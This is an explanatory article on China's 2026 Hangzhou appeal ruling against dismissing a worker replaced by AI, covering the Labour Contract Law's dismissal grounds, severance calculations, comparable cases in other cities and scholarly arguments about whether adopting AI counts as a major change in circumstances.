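# The 2026 Hangzhou ruling on dismissal after AI replacement, and China's October 2026 guidelines on AI and employment

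## The ruling, the guidelines and Chinese dismissal law

The Hangzhou ruling is a 2026 Chinese appeal decision on whether an employer may dismiss a worker because AI can do the job. The Intermediate People's Court in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China, held that a technology company had unlawfully dismissed a quality assurance supervisor surnamed Zhou. He had refused a lower post at lower pay after AI models took over his work. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, the court published the decision in a set of "typical" cases, which are decided cases that Chinese courts or agencies publish as examples and that do not bind other courts.

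Six months later the General Office of the State Council, the administrative office of China's cabinet, published guidelines on AI and employment. They contain 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Among other things, they urge employers to give affected workers advance notice and help them find new jobs. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) begins with this request. The guidelines are a policy document and do not change the wording of the Labour Contract Law, the statute that governs dismissal.

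### The dates, and why an April ruling became a May one

Zhou received his dismissal notice in January 2025, according to *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”* (张, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), a Zhejiang Daily investigation. He took the dispute to arbitration and won. The company sued in a district court in August 2025, lost, and appealed. 张 and colleagues date the appeal decision to April 2026.

The exact day of the judgment is less certain. Digital Policy Alert's *Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court issued judgment determining that companies cannot terminate employees* (2026) gives it as 28 April, but Fortune (2026) noted that the court's own article about the case has the same date. Courts choose typical cases from disputes they have already decided, so it is safest to treat 28 April only as the date the article was published.

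The court published the case shortly before International Workers' Day on 1 May, so most of the world heard about it in May. Anyone who later dated the ruling from the coverage would have placed it in that month. Caixin Global's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) appeared in English on 30 April. Fortune carried a Bloomberg story on 3 May, and on the same day Semafor's *Chinese court says AI displacement is no excuse for firings* (2026) dated the ruling to "last week". On 5 May, Wang's *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (2026), in China Daily, called Zhou's dispute only "a recent case".

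This matters because October news coverage of the guidelines cited a precedent-setting court decision in May. That decision is very probably the Hangzhou ruling, although this is an inference from wording and timing. On 20 May, the New York Times article that ran in The Star as *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026) opened with the Hangzhou case, which it correctly dated to "late last month". It also called a series of Chinese rulings on AI and jobs "precedent-setting".

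The only other serious candidate for the "May decision" is a ruling by the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court, in southern China, which also ruled against a company that had dismissed a worker, a graphic designer surnamed Wei, on the ground that AI could do the job. 央广网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026), a report from the website of China National Radio, gives no date for the judgment, so the court may have handed it down in May. But the report is dated 25 June and treats the case as fresh news, so this is unlikely to be the "May decision". A Beijing dispute over a map data collector is an even weaker match, because an arbitration panel decided it and the city's labour bureau published it on 26 December 2025, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) mentions similar decisions in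 other major cities, so an obscure May judgment remains possible. None of these cases received nearly as much publicity as Zhou's.

The guidelines are dated 16 October 2026, and the General Office released them on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026).

### From arbitration to final appeal

Under China's Labour Dispute Mediation and Arbitration Law, a worker who wants to contest a dismissal must normally go to a labour arbitration commission before going to court. The commission is a public body that charges the parties no fee. Mediation beforehand is optional. The worker has one year to apply for arbitration, from the day he or she knew or should have known of the violation.

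Either side may reject the award and sue within 15 days in a basic-level court, which in a large city means a district court. The court then hears the dispute afresh. Zhou's employer lost the arbitration and sued in what Caixin Global identifies as the Yuhang District Court. For some money claims of up to twelve months of the local minimum wage, however, the award binds the employer at once, and the employer can only ask an intermediate court to set it aside on narrow grounds such as a legal error or forged evidence. Zhou's award of more than 260,000 yuan was far above that limit.

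The party that loses in the district court has 15 days to appeal to the intermediate court. Chinese civil procedure allows one ordinary appeal, so the intermediate court's judgment is final and takes effect immediately. A party may still apply for a retrial, but this is an exceptional remedy, and applying does not by itself suspend enforcement. Most dismissal disputes therefore end at city level, without a ruling from the provincial high court or the Supreme People's Court.

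### The grounds for dismissal

China does not have at-will employment. To end a contract before it expires, an employer needs a ground in the Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, and has to prove the facts behind it if the worker sues. The law provides four routes for ending a contract early.

| Route | Provision | Notice | Severance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the worker | Article 36 | As the parties agree | Due if the employer proposed the ending |
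| Fault of the worker | Article 39 | None | None |
| Dismissal with notice | Article 40 | 30 days in writing, or an extra month's pay | Due |
| Economic layoff | Article 41 | Separate collective procedure | Due |

Fault includes a serious breach of company rules, or dereliction of duty that causes the employer major damage. An employer cannot dismiss a worker for fault merely because software has become cheaper than the worker.

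Article 40 covers three situations in which an employer may dismiss a worker who has done nothing wrong. The first is when, after a period of medical treatment, the worker can do neither the old job nor another that the employer arranges. The second is when the worker is incompetent and remains so after training or a transfer. The third, in Article 40(3), is when circumstances have changed so much that the contract can no longer be performed. Zhou's employer relied on this ground.

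Article 41 lets an employer lay off a group of workers for listed economic reasons, including major technological innovation. *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (周, 2026), a report for the newspaper Workers' Daily, says that disputes over AI replacement mainly concern these two provisions and that neither was written with AI in mind.

To dismiss a worker under Article 40(3), an employer has to establish three things:

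1. The objective circumstances on which the parties based the contract have undergone a major change. Standard examples are the relocation of the company or its merger with another.
2. The change has made it impossible to perform the contract.
3. The employer and the worker have held talks on changing the contract and have failed to agree.

An employer must meet all of these conditions. A company that has moved to another province must still discuss new terms with its staff before dismissing them, and even long talks do not justify a dismissal if no major change took place. In the Guangzhou case the employer met none of the conditions, including the one on talks. It had negotiated with Wei about severance pay but could not prove that it had seriously discussed a different job. Chen Shiyuan, the judge who handled the appeal, told 央广网 that an employer must hold such talks with the worker even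 when a major change has occurred.

If any of the three conditions is missing and no other ground applies, the dismissal is an unlawful termination. The practical effect is mostly financial.

### What a dismissal costs

Severance is one month's wages for each full year of service. Any remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one earns half a month's wages. The monthly wage is the worker's average over the twelve months before the contract ended, including bonuses and allowances. Chinese lawyers call the number of months' wages owed "N".

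An employer who dismisses a worker under Article 40 without 30 days' written notice owes a month's wages in place of the notice, in addition to severance ("N"). The total is known as "N+1". A worker whose termination was unlawful may claim twice the severance, or "2N".

Suppose a worker earns a steady 10,000 yuan a month and is dismissed after three years and four months. N is 3.5, so severance is 35,000 yuan. If the dismissal came four months later, the part-year would count as a full year and severance would be 40,000 yuan. The table shows severance for several lengths of service.

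| Length of service | Severance (N) | Lawful dismissal without notice (N+1) | Unlawful termination (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5,000 yuan | 15,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan |
| 1 year | 10,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan |
| 3 years 4 months | 35,000 yuan | 45,000 yuan | 70,000 yuan |
| 3 years 8 months | 40,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan | 80,000 yuan |
| 10 years | 100,000 yuan | 110,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan |

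The penalty for an unlawful dismissal thus depends heavily on length of service. An unlawful dismissal costs the employer no more than a lawful one with pay in place of notice if the worker has exactly one year of service, but 90,000 yuan more if the worker has ten. An employer that replaces long-serving staff with AI therefore stands to lose much more than one that replaces recent recruits if Article 40(3) does not apply.

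Severance is capped for highly paid workers. If a worker's monthly wage is more than three times the local average for the previous year, severance is calculated on three times the average and no more than twelve years of service. If the local average is 8,000 yuan, the ceiling is 24,000 yuan. The worker on 10,000 yuan is below it, so neither limit applies and fifteen years of service bring the full 150,000 yuan. A colleague on 30,000 yuan with the same fifteen years gets 24,000 times twelve, or 288,000 yuan, instead of the 450,000 yuan the uncapped formula would give. The payment for unlawful termination is twice the severance, so the colleague could claim at most 576,000 yuan.

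Many employers have already paid some compensation by the time a dispute starts, and the court then orders them to pay the difference. Wei, the Guangzhou designer, had worked for the company for more than three years and received a little over 33,000 yuan in severance and a little over 8,000 in place of notice. The district court awarded him about 35,000 more, and the intermediate court upheld the award. This roughly matched the severance he had already received, bringing the total to about 2N. The courts do not seem to have deducted the notice pay, since the award would then have been closer to 27,000.

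Under Article 48 of the Labour Contract Law, a worker who was unlawfully dismissed may ask for the job back, and the employer must then continue the contract if it can still be performed. If it cannot, or if the worker prefers not to return, the employer pays double severance instead. The invented worker with three years and four months of service would be choosing between the old job and 70,000 yuan, though an employer that has handed the whole job to AI could well argue that the job no longer exists. In Zhou's case, the court ordered the company to compensate him on the 2N standard, as DW (2026) reported.

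## What the Hangzhou courts decided

Zhou started in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan a month. His job was to check an AI model's answers. According to the Hangzhou government's text, which draws on the file the court released, he matched users' questions with large language models (AI systems that produce text) and filtered out content that was illegal or violated privacy. *观察｜AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘* (斯凯, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that Zhou checked each answer for factual errors and skewed values.

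The court did not name the employer, according to Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, and descriptions of it vary. The Hangzhou government calls it an AI-related technology company, while Wang and Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* both call it a fintech firm. The difference probably arises because Zhou had worked for a financial company in Hangzhou and then transferred to its newly founded technology subsidiary, as the investigation by 张 and colleagues reports. The transfer also affected the size of his award.

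### The transfer and the dismissal

About two years later the company told Zhou that it was moving him from supervisor to an ordinary post in operations at 15,000 yuan a month, a cut of 40%, or 120,000 yuan a year. It argued that the AI had improved and could now do the checking by itself. Zhou was 35. 张 and colleagues describe him as his family's main earner, with a mortgage, a son who had just started kindergarten and parents to support. He refused the move. Talks failed, and in January 2025 the company ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan.

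Reports disagree on whether the demotion and pay cut took effect. Swezey (2026), in *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*, the Bloomberg story that Fortune carried, writes that the company demoted Zhou and forced him to take the pay cut. Most other accounts say the company proposed these changes and he refused, and the figures for his compensation suggest he was still earning 25,000 yuan when he left.

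张 and colleagues put the transfer notice two years after Zhou took up his post. That timing is easier to believe than Sixth Tone's, which places the proposal in early 2025, amid the excitement over the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. DeepSeek released R1, the language model behind most of that excitement, on 20 January 2025, and Zhou's dismissal notice came the same month, which leaves very little time for the proposal in between.

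It is also unclear when Zhou learned the company's reasons. 周 reported in Workers' Daily that the company formally relied on a major change in objective circumstances. The Hangzhou government mentions restructuring and reduced staffing needs. China Youth Daily's *以AI替代为由优化员工合法吗* (2026) says the stated ground was the impact of AI technology. But Sixth Tone reports that Zhou found out only during arbitration that AI was behind the transfer. If so, the company was not fully open with him in the talks. The outcome did not depend on this, because the courts considered the AI explanation and rejected it.

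### Three decisions for Zhou

Zhou went to arbitration to ask for more money, and he won at every stage. No account mentions him asking for his old job back, although the law would have allowed it.

| Stage | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labour arbitration | Not reported | Dismissal unlawful, additional compensation due |
| Yuhang District Court | Company sued in August 2025; date of judgment not reported | Dismissal unlawful |
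| Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court | April 2026 | Appeal rejected, district court's decision upheld |

Legal time limits help narrow down the missing dates. Parties have 15 days to sue after an arbitration award, so a lawsuit in August 2025 points to an award in July or August. An intermediate court normally has three months to decide an appeal, which suggests that the district court ruled around the turn of the year. The Independent's *Chinese court rules AI no excuse to fire workers* (2026) gives the publication date, 28 April, as the date of the appeal ruling.

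A worker in Zhou's position could not have counted on winning in arbitration. China Youth Daily reported that arbitrators found nothing unlawful in the dismissal of Wei, the Guangzhou designer, and rejected the claim. Wei had to sue to get more than the original payment.

Zhou spoke to China Youth Daily in early May 2026 under the assumed name Zhou Wei. He said that after more than a year of proceedings he still could not understand why the company had ended his contract. His lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, told the New York Times that Zhou had lost income and suffered "acute professional anxiety". The Star reprinted the article as *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026). The commentary by 斯凯 cites a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that Zhou had not found a suitable new job since the dismissal.

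### The holdings

The deciding question in the appeal was whether AI taking over Zhou's work counted as a major change in objective circumstances. The intermediate court decided that it did not. According to the Hangzhou government's summary of the decision, the company's grounds were not comparable to a relocation or a merger.

In its own article on the case, which Michigan Public and Swezey quote, the court added that these grounds were not "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties". This finding is about the reasons the company gave, and the court may not have examined the company's accounts. The company had referred to reduced staffing needs, so the court evidently distinguished a shrinking business from one that needs fewer people because software does part of the work.

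The court also found that the company had not shown that the contract was impossible to perform. The court does not appear to have ruled that AI can never make a contract impossible to perform.

The court held that the alternative job was not a reasonable offer because the pay cut was so large. Wang reports that the court also stressed that any change of job should be negotiated fairly. It is unclear from the reports what salary the court would have accepted, or whether it would have accepted an offer at full pay without the supervisor's rank.

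The finding that there had been no major change was enough by itself for the company to lose under Article 40(3). Even offering Zhou another job at 25,000 yuan would not have given the company the ground it needed for dismissal, although Zhou might have accepted the job and not brought a case.

The district court seems to have reasoned in much the same way. According to 斯凯, it accepted that bringing in AI to raise efficiency was a legitimate technical innovation, but not that this was a major change that prevented the contract from being performed. This is a commentator's summary, so it is a less reliable guide to the court's words than the text the intermediate court published.

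### The court's general remarks and the judge's comments

Chinese courts usually publish a typical case with comments on its wider significance. The Hangzhou court did so here, and news reports have often not distinguished these comments from the decision.

The Star quotes the court as writing that AI should free up labour, promote employment and improve people's lives, and that employers may modernise as long as they also consider workers' rights. These are policy statements that few employers would dispute, and they do not settle whether a particular dismissal is lawful.

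The court also gave practical advice, according to CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. It encouraged firms to train workers for more skilled posts before considering a sideways transfer, and to compensate them for added costs such as a longer commute. It also encouraged workers to keep their skills up to date. None of the accounts lists a lack of training among the reasons why Zhou's dismissal was unlawful. Jiang nevertheless told Sixth Tone that courts would in future check whether a company had met its obligations to train and reassign staff. She may be right, but she was the winning lawyer, and her prediction goes further than the reported holdings.

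The court's broadest remark, in a separate statement cited by Swezey, was that companies cannot unilaterally lay off staff or cut their pay because of technological progress. Taken literally, this would cover far more than Zhou's case, which involved one dismissal and one rejected offer. The judges did not have to decide whether technological progress could ever justify a layoff under a different article of the law.

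Judge Shi Guoqiang of the court's fifth civil division, who handled the appeal, told Sixth Tone that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper. He contrasted this with reasons he considered objective, such as cuts to the business or the need to reduce losses. This is close to the published reasoning and helps explain it. He told 张 and colleagues that using AI to save money is a business decision, and that capital and employees should share the gains from technology. His comment about sharing the gains is an opinion about fairness, and the court did not award Zhou any of the company's savings from AI.

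### How the award adds up

The exact award was 261,695 yuan, according to *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (新闻日日睇, 2026), a post by a Guangzhou television news programme. That is more than twice what double severance would come to. Zhou had held his post for two years and two or three months, which counts as 2.5 months' wages. At 25,000 yuan a month, severance would be 62,500 yuan and double severance 125,000.

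But the award of 261,695 yuan is also 50,000 yuan less than the 311,695 yuan the company offered Zhou when it dismissed him. If the award were all he was due, he would have received less than that offer despite winning three times.

Both oddities disappear if the award was a top-up, as it was in the Guangzhou case. If the company paid Zhou the usual N+1 and the courts then ordered it to pay the rest of double severance, the payment and the award would add up to 2N. Their total is 573,390 yuan, so N would be 286,695 yuan. Subtracting this from the 311,695 yuan that the company paid leaves exactly 25,000 yuan for the month's notice, which was Zhou's monthly salary. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the calculation did not use his salary.

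| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Severance (N) | 286,695 yuan |
| One month's pay in place of notice | 25,000 yuan |
| Paid at dismissal (N+1) | 311,695 yuan |
| Due for unlawful termination (2N) | 573,390 yuan |
| Difference still owed | 261,695 yuan |

The wording of some reports fits this reading. The Hangzhou government says the arbitrators supported Zhou's claim for "additional compensation", and Information Age's *Tech worker replaced by AI wins court battle* refers to "extra compensation". Sixth Tone describes the award as covering unlawful dismissal "and related losses", but if the calculation is right, the award includes nothing for other losses.

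The severance of 286,695 yuan is exactly 11.5 months' wages at 24,930 yuan a month. That monthly wage is slightly below Zhou's salary, perhaps because his average over the previous year was lower or because the cap for high earners applied. Under the rule for part-years, 11.5 months' wages corresponds to between 11 and 11.5 years of service. Zhou's service would therefore have begun between the summer of 2013 and January 2014, about nine years before he joined the technology company.

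The most likely explanation is that his time at the financial company counted toward his years of service. Under the regulations that implement the Labour Contract Law, a worker who changes employer for reasons other than their own keeps their earlier years of service, unless the old employer has already paid severance for them. A transfer to a subsidiary on the parent company's instructions is a standard example. 张 and colleagues report that Zhou had more than ten years' experience in his line of work, which is consistent with this explanation, but they do not say that he spent all of it with one group of companies.

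No published account explains the award, so this is an inference, but it suggests that the two sides never disagreed about Zhou's length of service. With N at 2.5 months' wages, an N+1 payment would have been 87,500 yuan, and the company offered more than three times that before arbitration. They disagreed about whether the dismissal was lawful, and a finding that it was unlawful was worth another 261,695 yuan to Zhou.

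On this reading, Zhou received 573,390 yuan in all, more than twice the sum in most news reports. The courts deducted his notice pay, which the Guangzhou courts seem not to have done for Wei. Without that deduction, Zhou would have received 25,000 yuan more.

### What the headlines got wrong

Many people learned of the case from headlines saying that Chinese companies may no longer replace workers with AI. Caixin Global's headline was more careful, saying that companies cannot fire workers "simply" to replace them. Swezey's headline had no such qualification, and Wang's declared both AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal.

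The court reviewed one dismissal and the one legal ground the employer gave for it. The reported decision does not prevent the company from using AI to check its model's answers, the work Zhou used to do. The court did not have to rule on dismissal by agreement or economic layoffs, because the company had attempted neither. It found that the pay cut made the alternative job unreasonable, but it did not bar employers and workers from agreeing on lower pay.

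The Star's article contains a different mistake. It says that in Zhou's case and two similar ones, the courts held employers responsible for keeping workers on the payroll even if AI had made their jobs redundant. Zhou remained dismissed, and the company had to pay him more for dismissing him.

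## Whether adopting AI is a major change in objective circumstances

Zhou's employer lost because the Hangzhou courts did not accept that handing his work to AI was a major change in objective circumstances. The Labour Contract Law does not define the phrase. Decision-makers in Beijing and Hangzhou have read it as excluding an employer's own decision to adopt AI, but a Shanghai court upheld a dismissal after a company brought in much simpler software.

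### Where the definition comes from

Article 26 of the Labour Law of 1994 allowed dismissal for a major change in objective circumstances, in almost the same words as Article 40(3) of the later Labour Contract Law. The Ministry of Labour explained the phrase later that year, and AnJie Broad Law Firm's *Interpretation And Application Of The Allowed Dismissal Due To Great Changes* (2020) calls this explanation the only official national interpretation. The ministry defined objective circumstances as force majeure (an event that nobody could foresee, avoid or overcome, such as an earthquake) or other events that prevent the parties from performing all or part of the contract. Its examples were relocation, merger and a transfer of the company's assets.

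The ministry excluded the situations in Article 27 of the Labour Law, which dealt with economic layoffs. In 1994 the article covered only the reorganisation of a company close to bankruptcy and serious difficulties in production or business. The legislature did not add technological innovation to the grounds for layoffs until it passed the Labour Contract Law in 2007.

The legislature's own commentary on the 2007 law adopted the ministry's 1994 definition (labour law scholar Xiang Chunhua, *新冠肺炎疫情下劳动合同不可抗力事由的正当性及其效力*, 2020), so courts are applying that definition to AI cases.

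That definition does not require every qualifying change to be unforeseeable or outside the employer's control. AnJie Broad takes the unforeseeability requirement from the general contract law doctrine of change of circumstances. Under this doctrine, a party that can still perform a contract may have it altered or ended if an unforeseen event has made it plainly unfair. Xiang argues that Article 40(3) confuses this doctrine with force majeure, which applies when a party cannot perform the contract at all. Article 40(3) requires performance to be impossible, but a relocation or merger rarely makes it impossible, and companies can usually foresee both.

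### The argument from choice

The main argument against employers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A major change in objective circumstances must come from outside the employer's control.
2. Adopting AI is the employer's own choice.
3. Adopting AI is therefore not a major change in objective circumstances.

The Hangzhou court reasoned this way when it treated the use of AI as a strategic choice, Caixin Global reported. The Beijing arbitration published in December 2025 sets out the argument more fully.

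The worker in that case, surnamed Liu, joined a technology company on 1 July 2009 to collect map data by hand. In early 2024 the company switched entirely to automated AI collection and closed his department, navigation products. It dismissed him under Article 40(3) on 26 December 2024, according to L&E Global's *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision* (2026), a case note from an alliance of employment law firms.

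The arbitrators started from guidance that Beijing's high court and the city's arbitration commission had issued jointly. Taylor Wessing dates it to April 2024. Under this guidance, a major change in objective circumstances must be unforeseeable when the parties sign the contract, and it must make the main terms impossible to perform or so expensive to perform that it would be plainly unfair. Beijing Daily's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确* (2025) gives as typical examples natural disasters and a relocation, shutdown or change of production caused by new laws or policies. The arbitrators said that a company can neither predict nor resist such events.

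They then applied this to Liu's employer, which had introduced AI on its own initiative to stay competitive. The change was therefore neither irresistible nor unforeseeable, and by dismissing Liu, the company had shifted the normal risks of technological change onto him. Taylor Wessing adds that the company could not prove it had discussed a new job with him, and that this alone would have been enough for it to lose.

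The company sued and lost in two courts. The appeal court put less weight than the arbitrators had on the company's choice to adopt AI. According to L&E Global's summary, the court said the company was adjusting its business because of technological development and market changes. A company should foresee these risks in its normal operations, so the dismissal was unlawful. On this reasoning, the employer loses even if outside pressure led it to automate.

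### Relocations and mergers are choices too

The first premise, that a voluntary decision can never be a major change in objective circumstances, is hard to reconcile with the ministry's examples, because companies usually decide for themselves to relocate, merge or sell assets. The same objection applies to the Hangzhou ruling, because the court contrasted the company's reasons with a relocation or a merger.

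Beijing has avoided the inconsistency by narrowing the examples. Its guidance treats a relocation as a typical case only if a change in law or policy caused it. L&E Global's *Termination Based on Position Elimination After Merger Deemed Illegitimate* (2026) describes a dispute in which the Beijing Third Intermediate People's Court went further. The court held that a merger was a business decision, so the employer could not rely on it to dismiss a worker surnamed Jiang. This is consistent with the argument from choice, but under this reasoning few of the ministry's examples would qualify. The ministry's list can be partly defended because the Chinese wording refers to a company being absorbed by another, which may mean a takeover that the employer did not seek.

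A better distinction between AI and relocation is whether employees can still do their jobs as agreed. If a factory moves to another province, its workers can no longer work in the place specified in their contracts, whereas Zhou could have kept checking the model's answers if the company had wanted him to. But whether the contract can still be performed is a separate condition of Article 40(3), so this distinction does not show that a voluntary change can never qualify as a major change in objective circumstances.

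### When competitors automate

An employer could also dispute the second premise. If every competitor uses AI and charges half as much, a company that refuses to adopt it may not survive. *AI layoff compliance explained*, a guide by the legal translation firm CBL Translations, argues that the company still controls when it adopts AI, which system it buys and whether it dismisses anyone. This argument is strong against a profitable company that wants to save money, but weak when a company must adopt AI quickly to survive. The guide makes an exception for upheavals that force companies to automate to survive, but it describes such cases as extremely rare and cites no court decision that applied the exception.

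The Beijing appeal court's reasoning is a stronger reply because it treats competition as a normal business risk that the employer must bear. One argument for putting this risk on the employer comes from Hong Guibin, a Shanghai employment lawyer, who told China Youth Daily that the company receives the savings from new technology and so should also take responsibility for finding the affected workers a place. This assumes that the company keeps the savings, but a company that automates only to keep up with its competitors may have to pass them on to customers through lower prices.

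Some judges have been more open to employers' arguments. Chen Shiyuan, the judge in the Guangzhou designer's case, told the newspaper Workers' Daily that whether adopting AI counts as a major change depends on whether AI's replacement of a particular job in a particular industry has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. An employer with enough evidence about its industry could in principle meet this test.

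A court in Yantai, Shandong, also decided a case mainly on the evidence. 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), a report on a local news site, describes a cashier surnamed Kang whose company abolished the post in 2024 because it was automating its financial system. The court found that the company's contracts and internal resolutions showed how it had made the decision, but not that the new technology had directly and necessarily eliminated the job. Because other finance staff were still working, the court found that Kang's contract had not become impossible to perform. Kang received a further 78,000 yuan. The reported reasoning does not treat the employer's choice of the technology as enough on its own to rule out a major change in objective circumstances.

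### Whether better AI is unforeseeable

Zhou's employer could not easily claim that progress in AI had surprised it. Zhou had been correcting its model's answers, and 张 and colleagues report that the company relied on his experience to improve the model. It probably would not have helped the company to argue that it had expected slower improvement, because a company can foresee a risk without knowing when it will happen.

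Liu's case is harder. Under Beijing's guidance, the test is what the employer and the worker could have foreseen when they signed the contract. Liu joined the company in 2009, and a mapping company probably could not have predicted then that AI would take over data collection fifteen years later. The appeal court did not need to find that it could, because it described the risk much more broadly, as technological development and changes in the market.

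If foreseeability is read this broadly, companies can foresee almost anything that happens in business, and Article 40(3) covers little more than disasters and changes in law. Beijing's courts seem willing to accept this. But Liu could also have foreseen in 2009 that technology would develop, so foreseeability alone does not explain why the employer should bear the cost. The argument also needs the premise that employers take business risks in return for profits and employees generally do not. Chen similarly said that employers cannot pass the normal risks of updating technology on to workers.

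Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, thinks the existing rules are poorly suited to replacement by AI. According to China Youth Daily, Yin argues that such replacement is part of industrial upgrading and differs from the external changes Article 40(3) was designed for. Yin wants the law to add a duty to resettle workers and to encourage regular training within companies. Hong sees no gap in the law and thinks courts only need to work out how to apply it to new technology.

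### The 2017 Shanghai dispute

The oldest well-known Chinese dispute of this kind seems to have ended in the employer's favour. In September 2017, Yicai Global's *Shanghai Court Hears First Arbitration Case on AI Replacement of Human Labor* described a dispute between a department store and a data analyst surnamed Wang, who had worked there for 13 years. The store introduced an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, software that combines a company's records and routine processes. The system took about ten minutes to do work that had taken a person eight hours. The store removed Wang from his post in January 2017 and dismissed him in May, after they failed to agree on a transfer. The case was still pending when Yicai Global reported it. 张 and colleagues mention a judgment but do not give the result.

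L&E Global's *Shanghai Court Upholds Legitimate Termination After AI-Driven Job Change* (2026) very probably describes the same case. Its data analyst, surnamed Gui, joined a retail company in June 2004, lost his position to an ERP system in January 2017 and was dismissed on 16 May. The job, length of service and dates of removal and dismissal match. The surname differs, but Chinese case reports often disguise names. The two accounts also differ by about a year on when the company introduced the system.

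The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court held that there had been a major change in objective circumstances, because the software had objectively reduced the company's need for the work and the position had ceased to exist. The company had repeatedly offered Gui a post in store management with the same rank and pay, and promised training. He refused, and the court found the dismissal lawful. L&E Global does not give the date of the judgment.

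Gui's employer made a much better offer than Zhou's did, but this does not fully explain the different results, because an offer alone cannot justify a dismissal under Article 40(3). The two courts disagreed about the law as well as the facts, since the Shanghai court considered what the software had done to the job, while the Hangzhou court considered why the company had brought in the technology.

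L&E Global describes Shanghai's approach as slightly more lenient than other regions'. The decisions collected by AnJie Broad suggest it was considerably more lenient than Beijing's, at least until 2020.

| Employer's reason | Shanghai | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Losses or operating difficulties | Accepted (Juki, 2017) | Rejected (Jiekai, 2019) |
| Outsourcing | Accepted (Bobst, 2017) | Rejected (Beijing Hualian, 2019) |
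| Reorganisation for efficiency | Accepted (TE Connectivity, 2016) | Rejected (Huiqing, 2019) |

None of these disputes was about AI. But if giving a job to an outside contractor is a major change in objective circumstances, it is hard to see why giving it to software would not be. AnJie Broad warns that some Shanghai judgments reached the opposite conclusion, so an employer there could not be sure of winning.

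Other decisions may have favored employers. 张 and colleagues found 12 disputes over AI replacement in China's online database of judgments, but they do not say who won them. The court did not uphold the arbitrators' decision against the Guangzhou designer. The Shanghai ruling offers only limited support to a company that replaces staff with a large language model today, because it concerned older software and an unusually good alternative job.

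### Shen Jianfeng's argument

In the Workers' Daily report by Zhou, Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, makes an argument that does not depend on choice or foreseeability. It starts from two similar phrases in the Labour Contract Law. Article 40(3) refers to a major change in "objective circumstances", while Article 41, on economic layoffs, refers to a major change in "objective economic circumstances".

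Under Article 41, a company has grounds for layoffs if it changes its products, introduces a major technological innovation or changes how it operates. Shen regards all three as changes in objective economic circumstances. He argues that replacing workers with AI is essentially a major technological innovation, so it belongs under Article 41 and cannot also be a ground for dismissing someone under Article 40(3).

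The wording of Article 41 supports him. The article lists bankruptcy reorganisation, serious business difficulties and technological innovation, then "other" major changes in objective economic circumstances, which implies that the first three are changes of the same kind. The ministry's 1994 explanation also kept the grounds for layoffs separate from objective circumstances, although innovation was not yet one of those grounds.

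Shen's argument has the advantage of making pressure from competitors irrelevant, because even a company with no real choice about adopting AI would be introducing a technological innovation.

However, the legislature may have listed innovation in Article 41 only to regulate large layoffs, without meaning to prevent individual dismissals for the same reason. Xiang's article treats Article 40(3) and the last ground in Article 41 as parts of the same rule, and attaches no importance to the word "economic". The Shanghai ruling also conflicts with Shen's reading, since it allowed an individual dismissal under Article 40(3) after a company introduced new software.

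His reading could also make it easier for an employer to dismiss 20 people than one. Article 41 applies only if an employer needs to lay off at least 20 people or at least 10% of its staff. Suppose a company with 300 employees uses AI to replace one bookkeeper. On his reading, it could not use Article 40(3), because the change is a technological innovation, and it could not use Article 41, because one dismissal is too few. If it replaced 20 bookkeepers, it could use Article 41, so it would have a reason to delay dismissals until it had 20 to make.

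This may matter less in practice than in theory. Yu Yue, a lawyer whom 周 interviewed, said few companies have used the layoff route for AI, because the criteria are unclear, the procedure is strict and the costs are high. A company with 300 employees can probably also find other work for one bookkeeper more easily than for twenty, or pay one bookkeeper enough to leave by agreement.

The employer could also transfer the bookkeeper. Beijing's high court has held that refusing a transfer can be a serious breach of discipline, according to L&E Global's *Employer can Terminate if Reasonable Job Change is Refused* (2025). The transfer must meet a genuine business need, be reasonable and consistent with the contract, and leave pay unchanged. The refusal must also break the company's rules. The employer could then dismiss the worker for fault, without severance. But if the bookkeeper accepts the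 new job, the employer has no ground for dismissal. On Shen's reading, a company that replaces one cooperative worker with AI generally cannot end the contract early without that worker's consent.

### Three invented cases

The differences between these approaches are easier to see in cases where the employer had less choice than Zhou's did.

An employer's case is strongest when a new law requires the automation. For example, a food company might employ an inspector to check packaging seals by eye until a new regulation bans visual inspection and requires automated scanners. Beijing's guidance already recognises shutdowns and changes of production that result from new laws. CBL Translations gives a similar example, in which regulators allow only fully automated companies to operate. Shen's argument has less force here because the inspector lost the job through a change in the law. The company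 would still have to discuss other work with the inspector, and its case would be weaker if the government had announced the ban before the inspector signed the contract.

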